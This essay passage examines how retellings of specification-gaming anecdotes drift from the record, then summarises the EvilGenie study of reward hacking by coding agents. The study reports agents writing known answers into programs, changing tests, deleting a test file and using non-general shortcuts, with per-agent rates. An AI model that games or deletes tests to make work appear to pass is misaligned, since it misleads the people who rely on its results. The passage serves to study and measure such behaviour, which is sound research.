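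Most of the accounts in the collections come from the people involved, which is a great advantage over gossip, and Lehman and colleagues describe theirs as fact-checked. Still, details change between tellings. Lehman and colleagues attribute the organisms that stopped replicating during a test to Ofria, whereas Dharna and colleagues credit the discovery to Wilke, Wang and colleagues, whose 2001 paper Ofria co-wrote. That may just be a loose citation. A more important change is that the later version refers to the organisms' "understanding of the test", when a program that halted on certain numbers would have been enough to produce the same behaviour.

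Lehman and colleagues also went further than the original experiments in their summaries of Thompson's chip and of the evolving mutation rates in Avida. In all three cases, the change made the story more striking. Three examples don't establish a general tendency, but they are a good reason to look up the original paper where there is one.

The story of the tank detector is the best-known warning about retelling anecdotes. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to recognise tanks in photographs. The network passes its tests but fails in use. Somebody then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, so the network has learned to detect the weather. Gwern Branwen, a writer who compared many versions of the story, found that their details conflict and concluded that it probably never happened.

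People presumably kept repeating the tank story because it is short, funny and technically plausible. A network can learn an accidental pattern in its data, as the networks that alternated between eating and refusing did in the experiment that Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune published. The story's lesson is therefore sound even if the event is fictional. But a fictional event can't count as a case, and a plausible mechanism is weak evidence that the event took place.

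Readers can check a story more easily if it has a named witness and a record made at the time. Most of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected have a named witness, but some lack a record from the time. For the tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents, they name the teacher, the university and the year, but the publications they cite describe earlier work with the same kind of network, not the contest. The story is probably true, since Miikkulainen taught the class and is a co-author, but it is harder to check than Thompson's experiment.

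Many of the entries in Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, came from Branwen, who had collected them on his page about the doubtful tank story as alternatives to it.

### A study that counts

Measuring a rate requires a fixed set of attempts and a record of all of them, including the honest ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) did this for AI coding agents. It used 154 hard programming problems from an existing test collection and made cheating easy. For each problem, an agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, some test cases and the script that ran the tests. The agent could read and change all of these files.

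The researchers withheld 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent. They also checked whether it had changed the test files and asked several language models to judge its solution. A person then reviewed anything flagged by any of these methods.

Nine of the problems were faulty, either because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or because some test cases broke the problem's own rules. Three commercial agents attempted the other 145 problems. They were Codex (using GPT-5), Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4), and Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

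| Result | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem honestly | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Made an honest attempt that failed | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Wrote in answers to known tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Used a shortcut that isn't a general solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Gabor and colleagues count only the third and fourth rows as reward hacking, which gives five cases in 435 attempts, or about 1.1%. Including the shortcuts would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%, so the definition affects the rate more than the choice of agent does. A typical shortcut solves small inputs by trying every possibility and returns a fixed answer for large ones. People would disagree about whether that is cheating or a reasonable last attempt. Gemini seems to have made the deletions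 to tidy up, and they gained it nothing because it had already solved those problems.

The counts are also small. Codex's 0.7% rate comes from a single case, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 3.8%. The true rates may be higher than reported, because the researchers only spot-checked the unflagged solutions.

On the nine faulty problems, Codex wrote in known answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice. An honest agent had little chance of passing some of these tests, because the expected answer was one arbitrary choice among several correct ones. The jump from about 1% to a third of attempts suggests that test quality has a large effect, although nine problems are too few to say how large.

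The hidden tests did not reliably distinguish shortcuts from legitimate programs. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed all the tests, including the hidden ones, while some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. Two of Claude Code's three hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests. Failed exploits like these don't make good anecdotes because they surprise nobody, but a study of how often agents try to cheat has to include them.

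Gabor and colleagues also tested ten models under a common set-up, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no significant trend over time across all the models. Anthropic's reasoning models did hack less as they became more capable, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not caught hacking. But the problems stayed the same while the models improved. Cheating is less useful on a problem that a model can solve, so the more capable models may still cheat on harder problems.

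Other studies have produced different rates for the same models, so none of these figures is the rate for a model in general. Gabor and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 attempts (2.3%) at more complex tasks. They also cite ImpossibleBench, which deliberately gives agents wrong tests. GPT-5 cheated on roughly 0% of ImpossibleBench's programming-contest problems but on 44% of EvilGenie's faulty ones. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model may be more likely to write in a correct alternative answer than a wrong one.

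The EvilGenie rates aren't rates for digital evolution either, because EvilGenie has no population and nothing selects among the agents' attempts. With selection, even a rate as low as Codex's could matter, because a long search would probably find an exploit and would keep it if it scored highest.
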